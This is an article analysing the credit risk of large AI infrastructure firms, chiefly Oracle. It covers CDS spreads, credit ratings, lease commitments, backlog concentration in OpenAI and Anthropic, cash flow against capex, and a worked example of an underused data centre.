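| Oracle's spread | Implied chance of default in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 basis points | 0.8% | 4% |
| 200 basis points | 3.3% | 16% |
| 385 basis points | 6.4% | 28% |

These percentages are too high to use as forecasts, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Some buyers may also be using Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against a general AI slump. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley told Fortune (2026) that worries about Oracle's ability to pay would be "an early indication" that people were getting nervous. If many investors treat Oracle as a gauge of the whole industry, their trades will push up its spread for reasons beyond Oracle itself.

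Investors may be more worried about the other four companies than they were in summer. Most of the largest companies had no traded CDS until late 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026), and an index of their spreads compiled by the research firm Bespoke rose steadily during 2026. One or two companies can push up an index, so the rise is weak evidence about Alphabet or Microsoft. In *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, DiMauro (2026) reported on investors buying protection in October, and the companies she named were Oracle and CoreWeave.

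Credit prices do not follow the size of the commitments. Alphabet's commitments are about three and a half times Oracle's, yet lenders consider it one of the safest borrowers in the world. Oracle's uncommenced leases grew by only about 11% over the summer, far less than its spread has risen since August. On the day the spread hit its record, BriefTea reports, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Lenders seem to worry more about whether OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, can pay than about how much rent Oracle owes.

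### Oracle's ratings

S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July, according to the trade site PPC Land. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, one notch above "junk". The other two large agencies reviewed Oracle on 2 November, before it sold new bonds. Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating on Oracle's senior unsecured debt and kept a negative outlook (Eastmoney, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026). Fitch affirmed its BBB issuer rating (Eastmoney, *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级*, 2026).

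| Agency | Oracle's rating | Notches above junk | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | 1 | Stable |
| Moody's | Baa2 | 2 | Negative |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Stable |

S&P's rating for Oracle was still BBB- on 4 December. Lebowitz puts the other four companies between AA and AAA. In *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, 董 points out that one more cut by S&P would raise Oracle's interest costs and also force some institutions to sell its bonds, because they can hold only investment-grade debt.

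S&P admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required". It had expected Oracle's capital spending to reach $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle then forecast $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P raised its estimate of that year's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. It could lower Oracle's rating again if it expects the company's debt to stay above 4.5 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), or no longer believes Oracle is on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

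PPC Land also reports that S&P adds $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations to Oracle's debt, which confirms the earlier estimate of how Oracle's $273 billion divides. But S&P cannot have included the full $273 billion in its forecast that Oracle's debt will be about 4.5 times EBITDA this fiscal year. Oracle's borrowings and commitments total about $403 billion, so that ratio would require EBITDA of about $90 billion, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026. S&P probably counts most leases only as they begin. On borrowings alone, Oracle's ratio was already about 4.3, compared with less than 1 at each of the other four companies, according to an analysis carried by the exchange operator Euronext.

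Some critics think even BBB- is generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, notes that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but only a 271% rise in its interest costs. That would require Oracle's average interest rate to fall by more than a quarter while its credit gets worse. Timing could explain part of the gap, because debt raised late in a year adds only a few months' interest that year. But Oracle's newest notes pay at least 7%, which makes Koharki's objection stronger than when he raised it in September.

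S&P answered on a July call with investors that Oracle "should be harvesting cash flow" in the third to fifth years of its contracts. S&P agrees that Oracle's finances are not investment-grade today, so the rating depends on a forecast about customers. Buyers of the swaps are worried about the same uncertainty.

### Debt and commitments compared with equity

Lebowitz adds each company's commitments to its debt and divides the sum by its equity. This raises Oracle's ratio from about 4 to more than 10, and Meta's from 0.36 to 2.08. The ratios for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are near 1. For comparison, he gives an average debt-to-equity ratio of 0.75 to 0.95 for S&P 500 companies, but that average leaves out their commitments.

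The ratios rank the companies plausibly, but they add undiscounted payments for future deliveries to money already borrowed, which is a different kind of obligation. Equity is also an imperfect measure of what a company can pay, because share buybacks reduce it without reducing the cash the business earns each year.

A narrower version counts only debt and uncommenced leases, and values the leases at 65% of their face amount, as in the 15-year example at 6%. For Meta in March, using the equity of about $244 billion and debt of about $88 billion implied by Lebowitz's ratios, this gives

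($88 billion + 0.65 × $183 billion) ÷ $244 billion ≈ 0.85.

Meta's ratio falls by more than half, to an ordinary level. Oracle's stays at about 9, because nearly all its commitments are leases and it has only about $33 billion of equity, calculated by the same method. The gap between Oracle and Meta is therefore wider than in Lebowitz's figures.

### How much of the backlog depends on two customers

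Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon offer their backlogs as evidence that customers will pay for the new data centres. The three had about $1.45 trillion of backlog at the end of March, 1.5 times the commitments that Nikkei's study counted for them. Their commitments have since passed $2 trillion.

A large part of that backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. OpenAI has also agreed to buy $138 billion of computing from Amazon, and Anthropic has agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft. If all of this was still outstanding in March, it made up about 31% of the three companies' backlog, not counting any commitments Anthropic had made to Google and Amazon.

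OpenAI also makes up roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, according to S&P. That is about $320 billion, close to the $300 billion in earlier news reports. OpenAI has therefore promised Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle a total of about $740 billion. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly and investors keep funding it. Lenders have shown some caution. 董 reports that they cut a loan to the investment company SoftBank, secured on its OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found the shares hard to value.

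Contracts can also be less firm than they first appear. PPC Land gives the example of Anthropic's agreement to rent computing capacity from SpaceX. Early reports described a multi-year commitment, but the agreement turned out to be a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Even if customers pay in full, most of their contracts end years before the leases do, and serving them is expensive. Moody's expects that Oracle's AI build-out, including chips and leased buildings, may cost more than $500 billion, about three-quarters of the $664 billion backlog Fitch gives for the company. The remaining quarter would have to cover electricity, staff, interest and any profit. This comparison is somewhat too harsh, because the buildings can earn money after the present contracts end and some customers supply their own chips. S&P says the economics of the business "remain opaque",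 so outsiders cannot yet calculate a reliable margin.

Meta has no comparable backlog. It sells advertising, mostly through auctions, and advertisers can stop buying at any time. Meta therefore doesn't depend on one or two AI companies, but no customer has contracted to pay for its new data centres. Its $810 billion of commitments are about seven times the cash its operations produced in 2025. S&P has mentioned that Meta might lease out spare computing capacity, as SpaceX does, which could eventually give it a backlog and put it in more direct competition with Oracle.

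### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the money behind the backlog comes from the companies that report it. In circular investment, a supplier buys shares in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the company's computing services. Providing those services costs the company $7 billion in cash.

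| Effect on the cloud company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash invested in the developer | −$10 billion |
| Cash received for computing | +$10 billion |
| Cash cost of providing it | −$7 billion |
| Net change in cash | −$7 billion |
| Revenue reported | $10 billion |
| Profit before depreciation and other costs | $3 billion |

The cloud company reports growing sales and a profit, but it has $7 billion less cash. In return it holds shares recorded at $10 billion. The shares may be worth far more than that if the developer attracts enough paying users, but otherwise the cloud company will have paid for its own sales.

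A circular deal does not prove that demand is false, because suppliers in many industries help customers finance purchases, and AI developers also have revenue from the public and from businesses. But a backlog figure does not distinguish between money earned from users and money recently raised from suppliers. S&P warns that demand could reverse if AI developers stop subsidising their own customers or cannot raise outside money. Both could happen together, since a developer short of funds would have to raise its prices.

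### Cash flow and the bills due in the next year

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its customers after paying its running costs. The table compares it with two overlapping measures of what the companies must spend. The 2025 cash flows come from the companies' own results, and Microsoft's figure is the sum of four quarters to match the calendar year.

| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Capex forecast, 2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments due in about a year |
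|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $195–205 billion | $213 billion (purchases only) |
| Microsoft | $160 billion | $170 billion | $218 billion |
| Amazon | $140 billion | $220 billion | $82 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $135–145 billion | $121 billion (purchases only) |

None of the four could pay for its 2026 capex from its 2025 cash flow. To cover it, cash flow would have to grow this year by 6% at Microsoft, by at least 17% or 18% at Meta and Alphabet, and by almost 60% at Amazon. Microsoft's position is a little better than it looks, because its capex includes finance leases that it pays for over many years.

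The last two columns overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice. Commitments that become running costs instead of capex will reduce operating cash flow. Amazon has the largest gap between cash and planned spending, but it probably also has the most freedom to cut back.

*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (S&P Global Ratings, 2026) forecasts that the five companies and SpaceX will all have negative free operating cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 while growth in capital spending slows. If the revenue comes a year late, the companies will have to borrow for longer, just as many of the new leases begin.

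A cash deficit does not by itself make default likely. The four stronger companies have little debt for their size, and Moody's said in July that investment-grade ratings in the sector faced no imminent risk (Ma, 2026, *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*).

Oracle has less financial leeway. Its free cash flow was negative $35 billion in the 12 months to August, according to Moody's. But Fitch counts more than $37 billion of cash and securities, not including the $20 billion Oracle raised in November. Together these exceed the deficit S&P forecasts for fiscal 2027, and only about $10 billion of Oracle's debt falls due in fiscal 2028. Oracle is therefore unlikely to run out of money in the next year. The greater risk comes later, if customers' payments fall short after the leases begin.

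### Bonds, shares and what they cost

Investors have so far been willing to fill the gap. Ma reports that, by S&P's count, large cloud companies and related businesses such as Nvidia sold $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, nearly eleven times as much as a year earlier. S&P expected sales of $400 billion for the full year. It also saw signs of investor fatigue, because the companies had to pay a larger premium over the yield on risk-free bonds.

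Even the strongest companies are raising larger sums than before. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, with backing from Berkshire Hathaway, according to PPC Land. EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026) reports that Microsoft, whose bond debt had been shrinking, offered $25 billion of new notes in early November. That is more than half of the $46.1 billion it had outstanding in June.

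Oracle raised its $20 billion the same week on costly terms, half from shares and half from notes. It sold the shares at $116, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale, and the notes pay between 7% and 8.65% a year (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026). A month later, its 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%.

Selling shares protects lenders, because Oracle never has to repay the money, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake. It also gets harder as the share price falls, and Oracle's share price had fallen 47% in 2026 by the start of December. Oracle told investors that the new money and its existing cash would be enough until the build-out pays for itself in fiscal 2029. In July, S&P expected Oracle to need more capital over the next two to three years.

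### What happens if a leased data centre is half empty

An example with invented amounts can show which costs fall when customers leave. Suppose a company rents a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year and fills it with $15 billion of servers that last five years. If customers use all the capacity, they pay $6 billion a year.

| Each year | Full | Half used | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0 |
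| Rent | −$1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Power and staff | −$0.5 billion | −$0.3 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| **Operating cash flow** | **$4.5 billion** | **$1.7 billion** | **−$1.1 billion** |
| Depreciation of servers | −$3.0 billion | −$3.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| **Profit before interest and tax** | **$1.5 billion** | **−$1.3 billion** | **−$4.1 billion** |

Over five years, the full data centre brings in $22.5 billion of cash, enough to cover the $15 billion spent on servers. The half-used one brings in $8.5 billion, leaving the company $6.5 billion short. Keeping it open still makes sense, because closing it would save only a little power and staff time. The company would also gain from filling the empty half at almost any price above the cost of electricity. If several companies did this at once, prices would fall for every company, including those with full data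 centres.

The balance sheet would change more abruptly. At the start, the company has $15 billion of servers and a right to use the building worth $9.7 billion. If it no longer expects to recover those amounts, it must write the assets down to what they are worth. A write-down from $24.7 billion to $14.7 billion would cause an immediate loss of $10 billion. The write-down would use no cash and would leave the lease liability at $9.7 billion. Depreciation would then be lower, so later reported profits would be higher even though the data centre earned no more cash than before.

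After five years, the company's servers are worn out and it still has $10 billion of rent to pay over the remaining ten years. It can buy new servers for a market with too much capacity, pay the landlord to end the lease, or sublet the building. If it sublet at half the rent, it would lose another $5 billion. Purchase commitments would make this worse, because suppliers could keep delivering servers that the company had ordered for customers who had since left.

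There is little sign of underuse today, and Oracle's GPUs are nearly full. S&P expects the pressure to come when contracts are up for renewal, and thinks Oracle would do worse than its rivals in a downturn. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of the empty space for their own work instead of building elsewhere, but this would not replace the lost revenue. According to 董, S&P acknowledged that the collapse of OpenAI would severely damage these three companies' balance sheets too.
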